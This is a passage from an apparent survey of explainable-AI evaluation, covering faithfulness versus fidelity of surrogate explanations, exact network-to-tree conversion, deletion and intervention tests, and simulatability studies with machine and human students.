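Changing an internal unit does reveal a difference between the networks. The table shows the effect of switching off the pairs network's unit for income and payments, or of lowering the counting network's total by one.

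| Facts that hold | Both networks, unchanged | Pairs network, one unit off | Counting network, total lowered by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | approve | approve | approve |
| Income and payments | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Income and residence | approve | approve | refuse |
| Payments and residence | approve | approve | refuse |
| One or none | refuse | refuse | refuse |

In the pairs network, the change affects only one kind of applicant. No adjustment to the counting network's total could do that, because all applicants with two facts have the same total.

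An applicant can use either rule, since the two are logically equivalent. The difference matters to someone who changes the network or its inputs. Suppose the lenders start to give partial credit, and an applicant scores 0.7 on each of the three facts. The total is 2.1, so the counting network approves the loan. Each pair adds up to only 1.4, so the pairs network refuses it. A person could have predicted this from knowing how each network works, but not from the loan table.

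### Why answers alone cannot establish faithfulness

The example supports a general argument about pedagogical methods:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it reflects the process that produces the network's decisions.
2. Different processes can produce the same decisions on every input.
3. A pedagogical method has access only to inputs and the network's answers.
4. Therefore, a pedagogical method cannot by itself establish that its explanation is faithful.

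Such explanations may still be faithful. A student that learns "at least two of three" from the counting network's answers has found the right process, but the answers don't show that it has.

By definition, faithfulness concerns a model's reasoning process, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers have no standard account of what that process is or how to compare two of them. Someone could describe the counting network as electrical activity in a chip, as a sum and a threshold, or as a rule about loan applicants. An explanation can be faithful at one of these levels and leave out everything at another, so anyone who claims faithfulness needs to specify the level.

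**Different processes can give the same answers.** Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness nevertheless assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They made this assumption explicit but did not endorse it. If it were true, perfect fidelity on every input would guarantee faithfulness.

The assumption is only half right. The two loan networks give the same answers by different processes, so high fidelity doesn't establish faithfulness. Low fidelity is still evidence against faithfulness, because two models that use the same process will give the same answers, leaving randomness aside, and a surrogate that gives different answers must therefore use a different process.

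The assumption also leads to a questionable test, which rejects any method that gives different explanations for two models with identical behavior. A method would fail this test for correctly reporting counting in one loan network and pairs in the other.

The premise concerns what is possible, and real networks may not present this difficulty. Vidal and Ferry describe the "Rashomon effect", in which models with nearly identical accuracy rely on different features. This is weaker evidence than the loan example, because equally accurate models can disagree on individual cases, and queries would then tell them apart. Knowing a network's design can also rule out alternatives. A network with a single unit cannot check three pairs separately, and anyone who knew that the original loan network was one logistic unit could recover its weights from four exact outputs. Those outputs would show how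 the network decides, but only when combined with a fact about its internal structure.

**Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs.** This is true by definition, but some attribution methods do the same. Removal scores, Shapley values and LIME are all computed from the network's outputs, so they give the counting and pairs networks the same scores, apart from random variation in sampling. Even gradients cannot distinguish two networks whose outputs are identical at all nearby inputs, because a gradient depends only on those outputs. This limitation is therefore no reason to prefer attribution to a surrogate.

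Many people need to know only what the network will do. For them, a surrogate is enough if it gives the same output as the network on every input that will ever come up. An applicant, for example, could use it to predict a decision. It isn't enough for an engineer who wants to repair the network, or for a court that has to decide which facts the network used. The surrogate's predictions can also be wrong if unfamiliar inputs turn up, as they did in the bracket-matching experiment by Friedman and colleagues.

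### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box with a separate explanation for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model, so an explanation that can't replace the model must be wrong somewhere. One that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't trust the explanation or the model. Rudin advises using a model that people can understand from the start.

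With perfect agreement, either lender could replace its network with a one-line rule, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to know how the existing network works. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and accused the program of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can imitate the program fairly well by using a feature that the program ignores.

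Queries could settle that dispute, unlike the one between the two loan networks. Someone with access to COMPAS could change a person's recorded race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changed. But the program is proprietary. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would at least discourage people from assuming that the program uses the same features as its surrogate.

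Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation is an approximation that loses information. They consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful, because researchers can find a counterexample to almost any method. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. Johansson and colleagues do something similar for agreement by attaching a fidelity estimate to each leaf of a tree. These estimates partly answer the 90% objection because they show users where the errors are likely to be. No equivalent measure existed for faithfulness when Jacovi and Goldberg wrote, and they left developing one as a challenge to the field.

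They also warn that researchers have to test any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Some researchers treated attention, the weights a language network uses to combine information from different words, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. The warning applies less to the models Rudin recommends for tables of data. One is a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Those rules are the model's actual calculation, so nobody needs to test whether they reflect it.

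Whether simple models are accurate enough depends on the task. Rudin reports that they often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. But Vidal and Ferry report that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. The advice is therefore strongest for tasks like assessing loan applications and weaker for analyzing photographs, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains.

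Rudin also assumes that a perfect copy would be understandable, and writes that the original model would then count as interpretable. Researchers can now copy some models perfectly, but many of the copies are harder to read than the originals.

### Exact conversion

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm for turning a group of decision trees into one equivalent tree. The original trees split each feature at certain values, and these splits divide the space of possible inputs into boxes. The group's majority vote is the same everywhere inside a box, so the algorithm only has to find the smallest tree that matches that vote in every box. It does this by solving the problem for small regions and combining the solutions.

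Vidal and colleagues converted groups of ten small trees trained on six datasets. This table shows the average number of leaves for two of the datasets and for all six together.

| Dataset | Original ten trees | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Average of six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

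Rudin's reasoning works well on the rearrest data, where the exact copy can be smaller than the original and the single tree makes the group unnecessary. But on the breast cancer data, even the copy with the fewest leaves has 890.

Many of those leaves cover combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Pruning starts from the exact trees with the least depth and removes every split that has no training example on one side. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but agreement on every input is no longer guaranteed.

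Even without pruning, the copy is guaranteed only to match the group's answers. The group decides by a vote among ten trees, whereas the copy follows one path. In an example with data on seeds, the copy begins with a split that none of the original trees begins with. It has perfect fidelity to the group, but it doesn't describe how the group decides.

A conversion that uses the network's weights can preserve more of its decision process. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called RENTT for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so for any input each unit is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network up to its final transfer function is a linear formula. Each test in RENTT's tree checks whether one hidden unit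 is on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one pattern. Applied to the two loan networks, the same idea would need one test for the counting network and three for the pairs network, which would reveal a difference that querying them cannot.

A network with n hidden ReLU units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns. RENTT builds only the branches that the available data reach. For small networks with 12 hidden units, the trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. For a network with 96 hidden units, which predicted types of forest cover, the tree had 7,638,684 nodes. That network has only about 5,800 weights and biases, so the tree is a far longer description than the network, which fits Thrun's remark about networks being their own best description. Leaving out unused branches also limits the guarantee, because a new input may produce a pattern that isn't in the tree. RENTT can add the missing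 branch if the original network is still available.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees are too complex to understand. Each test weighs all the features at once, so even a tree with 39 nodes is harder to read than TREPAN's trees. But another program can search the trees, so users could look for the smallest change that would alter a decision, or find patterns that few training examples reached, where the network's behaviour may be unreliable. Unlike REASONX's answers about an ordinary surrogate, the results would be exact for the network wherever the tree matches it exactly.

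### Attribution against RENTT's "ground truth"

Monke and colleagues also use the trees to score features, multiplying each feature's value by its weight in the leaf's linear formula. They treat these scores as the correct answer when testing LIME, SHAP and a related method called BreakDown. The relative error, which is the typical difference from these scores divided by the scores' average size, ranged from 153% to 549% when the network predicted a quantity and from 1,696% to 10,379% when it predicted a class.

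These figures include differences in baseline, so they don't show that the other methods are wrong by that much. In a ReLU network, the weight in the leaf is the gradient, so RENTT's score is gradient × input, with a baseline of zero. SHAP's baseline is the average case, so the two scores can differ even when both are correct. Monke and colleagues deliberately kept this difference in their comparison because they consider the baseline part of each method. On two simple functions whose correct scores were known, SHAP and BreakDown agreed with RENTT apart from the baseline.

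For classifiers, RENTT scores the number that enters the final transfer function, which can be much larger than a probability. This may account for part of the bigger gap.

Feature rankings are easier to compare because they ignore the size of the scores. Monke and colleagues tested two methods that rank features over a whole dataset, SAGE and Shapley Effects. Both largely agreed with RENTT's rankings on five of eight datasets, but showed almost no agreement on car ratings and moderate disagreement on forest cover. So the choice of method can change which features appear most important, even when an exact copy of the network is available.

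### Testing a rule by changing the network

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* goes beyond agreement by intervening inside the networks. It examines three models that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The models are about equally accurate, and the researchers wanted to know whether they work in the same way. They looked for a simple rule that could stand in for the last stage of each model, and called a rule faithful if it met four criteria:

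- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's;
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's;
- its answers agree with the model's at a kappa of at least 0.8;
- it still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

The first three criteria concern behaviour, and the two loan rules would meet them for both loan networks, so only the intervention could distinguish the networks.

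The best rule for the model TabPFNv2 was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention the ninth layer gave to each. The best rule for TabICLv2 averaged the network's internal representations of each class and picked the class with the nearest average. TabPFNv2's rule met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets, and TabICLv2's met them on 43. The third model, Mitra, also seemed to use a weighted vote, but the rule's accuracy was 4.5 points too low.

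To test whether the vote mattered, the researchers gave every row equal attention in TabPFNv2's ninth layer. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always guessing the most common class. They also applied each rule to the other models' internal representations.

| Model | Its own accuracy | With a weighted vote | With the nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
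| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% |

This is good evidence that equally accurate models can work differently, but the evidence that each rule is complete is weaker. The equal-attention test shows that TabPFNv2 needs the ninth layer's attention, but other parts may contribute too, especially when there are many classes. The vote also trails TabPFNv2 by 5 points on average, more than the criteria allow, which suggests that it fits some of the other nine datasets poorly. The rule also takes the attention weights as given, so it leaves out how earlier layers determine them.

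If the rules are right, they should also predict how the models fail. The researchers replaced each value in the data with its rank in its column, which preserves the order but destroys the distances that an average depends on. TabICLv2 lost 10.1 points of accuracy, as expected, but TabPFNv2 lost 8.0, so the test hardly distinguished between them. The researchers write that the rules "are not claims about internal computation" and describe them as simple accounts of what the models do. That seems too cautious for a rule that has passed an intervention test, though it would be right for one that had passed only the first three criteria.

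Interventions can also mislead. Making a network pay equal attention to every row may put it in a state that never occurs in normal use, and this could cause some of the fall in accuracy.

### Deleting parts of the input

Randomisation tests check only whether an attribution's scores depend on the network's weights. Another test checks whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations, but a method that gave every input the same explanation would pass. The most direct test is to delete the features with high scores and see whether the output changes.

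Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this kind from earlier work. A common way to calculate them is

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without the highest-scoring features),

sufficiency = F(x) − F(only the highest-scoring features).

With good scores, comprehensiveness should be large, because removing the important features lowers the output, and sufficiency should be near 0, because those features alone are enough to produce the output.

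In the original loan network, the Shapley values pass the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests perfectly for an applicant with a steady income, no missed payments and a short residence. Those facts had values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the network's output is 0.88. Deleting the two facts with high scores reduces the output to 0.002, so comprehensiveness is 0.88. Keeping only those two leaves the output at 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.

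For an applicant with all three facts, each fact has a Shapley value of 1/3. Deleting any one of them reduces the output only from 0.998 to 0.88, so comprehensiveness is 0.12. The Shapley values look poor by this measure, although they divide the credit correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. That assumption fails here because the facts can substitute for one another.

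Deletion tests also use only the network's outputs, so the counting and pairs networks would get identical results. Passing a deletion test shows that the scores fit the network's behaviour on altered inputs, much as fidelity does for a surrogate, but it doesn't show that the scores reflect how the network computes its outputs.

A further objection is that the altered inputs are unnatural. A photograph with black patches may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output could fall because the picture is strange, not because the patches hid something important. One remedy is to fill the gap with something plausible, as Menadjiev and colleagues did for heart recordings. Another is *remove-and-retrain*. Researchers delete the highest-scoring features from all the training and test examples, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. The altered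 test examples then resemble the data the new network was trained on.

But the new network may learn to use other features. Suppose that income and payment record always go together in the lender's data, and that the old network used only income. If researchers delete income and retrain, the new network can use payment record instead and lose no accuracy. Income would then appear unimportant, although the old network used nothing else. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures how much information the remaining features hold, which depends on the data as much as on the network.

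### Comparing the attribution maps of teachers and students

When one network learns from another's answers, its attribution maps may show whether it has also learned to use the same parts of the input. In *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) trained student image classifiers that had about a tenth of their teacher's 25 million parameters. The students were about as accurate as the teacher, scoring 80% to 84% compared with its 81%. The researchers evaluated the teacher's and students' maps with two deletion tests and two measures of how well the maps covered the object in the picture.

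The teacher's maps scored better than the students' on three of the four measures, but did badly on one of the deletion tests. Students that learned only from the true labels generally had better maps than students that learned from the teacher. So copying a teacher's answers didn't reliably improve the students' maps, though this was a small study of one pair of architectures.

The deletion results may also be unfair to the teacher. Wilfling and colleagues blacked out random patches of the images while training the students, so that the students could handle deleted pixels, but they used a ready-made teacher without this training. Overlap with the object measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water.

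*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues) trains students to match the teacher's maps as well as its answers. It adds a penalty of 1 minus the similarity between the teacher's and student's maps for the class the teacher predicts. With GradCAM maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the penalty raised the student's agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 images per class, and from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full training set. The maps seem to carry useful information about the teacher that a student with few examples would otherwise miss.

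A student trained this way will have maps like the teacher's, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence that the two networks work alike. Networks can also make similar predictions with different maps. Jacovi and Goldberg cite experiments in which researchers trained language networks to copy another network's predictions while producing different attention maps.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore include a test that doesn't rely on the maps. They used photographs in which the background almost always indicated the class, and a teacher trained separately to ignore the background. Then they tested the students on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. Students that had matched the teacher's maps did better than students that had learned only from its answers. This is still evidence from behaviour, but in these photographs relying on the background leads to a different answer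 than relying on the object.

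## Simulatability: whether explanations help a student predict the network

Simulatability is easier to measure than faithfulness, which is hard to test because nobody can look up how a network reached its answer. To measure simulatability, a researcher teaches one student with explanations and another without them, gives both the same unseen inputs, and checks which student better predicts the network's answers.

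### Simulation accuracy and the gain from explanations

*Simulation accuracy* is the share of unseen inputs on which the student correctly predicts the teacher's output. For class labels, it is calculated the same way as fidelity. The important measure here is the gain, which is the accuracy of a student taught with explanations minus that of a student taught with only the same inputs and answers.

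Suppose a student learns to predict the loan network from records in which a steady income and a clean payment history always go together. The student guesses that income decides everything, and is right about six of the eight kinds of applicant, or 75%. Another student sees the same records with a note that all three facts count equally, can work out that any two are enough, and gets all eight right. The note therefore raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. If the researcher had tested both students on more records of the same kind, both would have scored 100%, and the test would have shown no benefit from the note.

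As with fidelity, a student who already knows the task can score well without learning anything about the network. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier on people, therefore counts a response as successful only if it matches the classifier's choice, even if that choice is wrong. Many researchers also draw half of the test cases from the network's mistakes, so that someone who ignores the network and always answers correctly scores only 50%.

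So far the student has had to predict the network's answer for a new input, a task called *forward simulation*. In *counterfactual simulation*, the student sees an input and the network's answer, then predicts the answer for an altered version of that input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers.

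### Leakage

Suppose a program explains a network's answers about film reviews by highlighting the first word whenever the network answers "yes" and the second word whenever it answers "no". A student who sees the highlights during the test will soon work out the code and predict every answer without learning anything about how the network decides. This problem is called *leakage*. If the student sees highlights only during training, the code doesn't help on the test, because the new reviews have no highlights.

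An explanation can leak the answer without being designed to. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that LIME reports a predicted probability along with its scores, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of a test case can usually read off the answer. They avoid this by explaining some cases and testing people on others. In their counterfactual test, people may look at the explanation of the original input while they predict the answer for the altered one.

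A student can keep a global surrogate in view throughout the test because it isn't adapted to the case being tested. For example, a loan officer who can see the rule "at least two of three" still has to apply it to each applicant.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the explanations in the test and tried to correct for leakage afterwards. They worked with explanations in sentences, some written by people and some by language models. Their student was another language model, which made three predictions for each case: one from the input x, one from the explanation ê, and one from both. If the student could predict the answer ŷ from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average gain separately for the n<sub>1</sub> leaking and the n<sub>0</sub> non-leaking cases:

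LAS<sub>k</sub> = (1/n<sub>k</sub>) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]), for k = 0 and k = 1,

LAS = ½ (LAS<sub>0</sub> + LAS<sub>1</sub>).

Here 1[ŷ | x, ê] is 1 if the student predicts correctly from the input and explanation together, and 1[ŷ | x] is 1 if it does so from the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the student's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The average gain over all 100 explanations is 17 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is 5 points because it gives the two groups equal weight.

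The adjustment made a large difference. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With one model's explanations, the student predicted 93.7% of the answers, yet the leakage-adjusted score was −15.8 points, mainly because the non-leaking explanations misled the student. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 points on this task and 14.7 on a set of commonsense questions. They also leaked about 97% and 85% of the time, respectively, so Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. But because leaking and non-leaking explanations are weighted equally, the 3% of human explanations that didn't leak on the sentence task determined half of their score.

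Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, a worthless code can still score well. If a student is right 70% of the time from the input alone and always right with the first-word code, the leaking group shows a gain of 30 points. If the one remaining explanation makes no difference, the final score is 15, slightly above the score for people's explanations on the commonsense questions. The objection seems right, because sorting the cases by leakage doesn't remove the leakage from the group that has it.

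### Student networks that learn from highlights

Pruthi and colleagues use networks as students and show them explanations only during training. Their main teacher was BERT-base, a language network pre-trained on a large body of text, which they trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It classified about 93.5% of the reviews correctly. The students learned from the teacher's predictions on other reviews, in which some words were highlighted as explanations.

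The highlights came from seven attribution methods. LIME, gradient × input, integrated gradients and attention were introduced earlier. The other three were the size of the gradient for each word; DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a blank reference input; and layer conductance, which scores units in an early layer and combines their scores for each word. Each method highlighted the top-scoring 10% of words, so that none could gain an advantage by highlighting more text. The choice of method greatly affected which words a student saw highlighted. LIME and integrated gradients shared only 16% of their highlighted words, compared with the 10% expected from random highlighting.

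The three controls were no highlights, random highlights, and "trivial" highlights, which marked the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one.

A network doesn't automatically know what to do with a highlight, so Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of using them. **Attention regularisation** changes where the student looks. The student's attention weights, α<sub>student</sub>, show how heavily it draws on each word, and training adds a penalty proportional to

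KL(α<sub>exp</sub> ‖ α<sub>student</sub>),

where α<sub>exp</sub> is spread evenly over the highlighted words and is almost zero elsewhere. The KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights match and grows as they move apart. **Multitask learning** gives the student a second job, which is to predict the highlights as well as the verdict. It minimises

−Σ<sub>i</sub> [log p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) + log p(e<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)],

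where y<sub>i</sub> is the teacher's verdict on review x<sub>i</sub> and e<sub>i</sub> marks the highlighted words. Both jobs share most of the student's weights, so practice at one can improve the other.

The researchers first checked both methods on highlights made by people. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Multitask learning didn't help until there were 900 reviews. When the researchers randomly removed more and more of the highlights, the students got steadily worse (a correlation of −0.72), so the score responds to this simple kind of damage.

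The table gives simulation accuracy for three of the set-ups with the BERT-base teacher. The BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and this version has no attention mechanism.

| Highlights | BERT-base student, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base student, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
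| None | 91.5% | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.0% | 77.1% |
| Gradient size | 91.6% | 94.3% | 77.3% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 94.4% | 77.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 92.0% | 74.8% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 94.1% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% |

In the first column, attention highlights raised the student's score by 2.4 points and integrated gradients raised it by 1.1. A student without highlights needed 2,000 reviews instead of 1,000 to reach 92.6%, so highlights from integrated gradients helped about as much as doubling the data. LIME's highlights did not help. Trivial highlights noticeably lowered the score, probably because they trained the student to concentrate on the opening of each review.

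Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial highlights never beat the control, which makes their test hard to game. The BiLSTM results contradict this. Trivial highlights gained 6.3 points and random ones gained 4.7, so much of the benefit must have come from training on a second task, regardless of what was highlighted. Attention highlights beat no highlights by 7 points, but beat random ones by only 2.3. With 8,000 reviews, the results were closer to what one would hope, with 85.1% for no highlights, 85.7% for trivial, 86.4% for random and 88.3% for attention. Random highlights are a safer baseline than no highlights for this kind of student.

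It is also unclear whether the BERT students learned anything specific to their teacher. Highlights on phrases such as "poorly acted" could just make a student better at judging reviews in general, and a student that always gave the true sentiment would have a simulation accuracy of 93.5%, the teacher's own accuracy. Scoring the students separately on the teacher's mistakes, as *NN2Rules* does for extracted rules, would help show whether they learned to predict the teacher or only to judge sentiment.

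Highlights also helped students of a question-answering network, especially when there were few examples. With 250 examples, the best way of using the highlights raised the student's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the teacher's, from 25.0 to 32.9. With 16,000 examples, the gain was under one point. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) extends the approach to translation.

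### How far the ranking depends on the student

A ranking of attribution methods isn't much use if it changes with every student. Pruthi and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Settings such as the size of the student's layers hardly affected the ranking (τ = 0.95), but across different students and ways of learning, the average τ was 0.52. Ignoring ties, that means two set-ups order a given pair of methods the same way about three-quarters of the time.

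The average correlation with deletion tests was lower, at 0.39. LIME ranked first on both deletion measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but was among the least helpful methods for students. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its linear model to sentences with words removed, which are much like the sentences used in deletion tests. LIME is therefore good at predicting the network's output on such sentences, but this may be of little help to a student who has to judge whole reviews.

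Pruthi and colleagues point out that attention also came first for BERT students that learned by multitask learning, which doesn't adjust attention weights directly. It did well even for the BiLSTM student, which has no attention to adjust. These results are their answer to the suspicion that attention came first because the students learned through attention.

This rules out the simplest version of the suspicion. But attention's lead was clearest when teacher and student were both BERT networks. For the BiLSTM student with 4,000 reviews, attention came third, behind layer conductance and integrated gradients. Attention highlights may suit students built like the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over a varied set of students. A high score shows that attention highlights are useful for teaching, but it doesn't settle the older dispute about whether attention weights reflect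 what produces the answer.

### Early tests with people

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their method on 30 crowdworkers, in three groups. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with the network's verdicts and highlights, then predicted its verdicts on 20 reviews without highlights. The network had got half of the reviews wrong. Average simulation accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant.

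The study was far too small to settle the question. The BERT student gained 2.4 points from attention. To reliably detect a gain of that size, each group would have needed to give about 5,700 answers, even if everyone were equally good at the task, but the groups gave only about 200 each. Still, the result makes a large benefit from either method look unlikely.

Hase and Bansal had run a more elaborate study with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a network would classify film reviews, and others predicted whether a network would classify a person as earning over $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the network's outputs for a set of inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same inputs again.

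Two of the five explanation methods showed a clear benefit in at least one comparison. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11.3 ± 8.8 points, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case, or prototype, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. But there were 20 comparisons, and one would be expected to be significant by chance alone. People's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it would help them. On film reviews, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

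Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected to this design because everyone saw the explanations second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They assigned different people to each condition and collected data from 1,150 participants, of whom about 240 per experiment passed the screening. Participants studied images with a classifier's answers, with or without attribution maps depending on their condition, and then predicted its answers for new images without maps. Another control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye in each image, which did not depend on the classifier.

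The table shows average accuracy divided by that of people taught without maps, so 1.20 means 20% higher accuracy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and occlusion covers one patch at a time.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
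| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a map that highlights the snow shows this immediately. In the last session, people who had learned with GradCAM maps predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for people taught without maps. For the foxes, none of the maps helped people predict the answers.

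Colin and colleagues suggest that an attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which properties of those parts mattered. Someone who learns that the ears matter still has to work out whether their length, shape or colour made the difference. Consistent with this explanation, maps were least useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Scores on a deletion test didn't predict which maps would be useful, and the relation may even have been slightly negative.

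### How accurate a heatmap has to be

Colin and colleagues compared methods that differed in many ways at once, including how cluttered their maps looked. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only correctness. The researchers generated wiggly curves, each with a peak or a valley at a random position, and told 200 people that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. There was no AI. The researchers assigned peaks to class A and valleys to class B, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. A heatmap marked part of each curve. For one group it covered the peak or valley exactly, and for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

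The heatmap stayed visible during the test without leaking the answer, because it showed where to look and not which way the curve went. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more:

| Heatmap in the right place | Average simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. Scores were clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could have been chance. At 70% correctness and below, nobody scored above 75%. So correctness matters to people, at least when it falls far enough and nothing else changes. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether a badly placed heatmap is useless or worse than none.

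Many people predicted at close to chance even with a perfect heatmap. Of the 51 people who had one, 23 predicted at least 80% of the classifier's answers. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since wiggly curves are hard to describe. Still, people could predict the classifier well without being able to say what it uses. Their confidence was also a poor measure of understanding, since 37% of those with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

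### Reading a surrogate and remembering it

Surrogates are meant to be read, and Craven and Shavlik measured how readable theirs were by counting nodes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on two kinds of global surrogate for small neural networks. One was a decision tree two or three levels deep, and the other was a list of weights to multiply by the measurements of a wine or a mushroom and add up. Each surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of the test cases. People predicted the network's answers with the surrogate in view in some trials and from memory in others.

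| Data and surrogate | In view | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, decision tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine, decision tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Anyone who followed the tree without error would have scored 90%. People scored 11 to 15 points below that when they could see the tree, even though no path had more than three questions, and they dropped by about as much again when they had to remember it. The weights were easier to remember, and scores with the weights visible did not differ significantly from scores from memory. On the wine data, people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% from memory, well above those who had learned the tree. On the mushroom data, where the features combine in less regular ways, people did better with the tree than with the weights as long as they could see it (78.7% against 65.6%).

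Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to flip the network's answer by changing one measurement, which was much harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. Everyone in the study had a surrogate and got feedback on the network's answers, so these figures compare surrogates but don't measure the benefit of having one.

### Machines as stand-ins for people

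Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so machine students are an appealing alternative. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using them only to choose which explanations to test on people. The researchers train a model on exactly the information that participants would see, including the explanation of the test case, and measure its accuracy. In the tasks they examined, when two explanations led to very different accuracy for the model, they also did so for people. The researchers warn against treating the model's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy. The model's success shows that an explanation contains the needed information, but people may still fail to find it.

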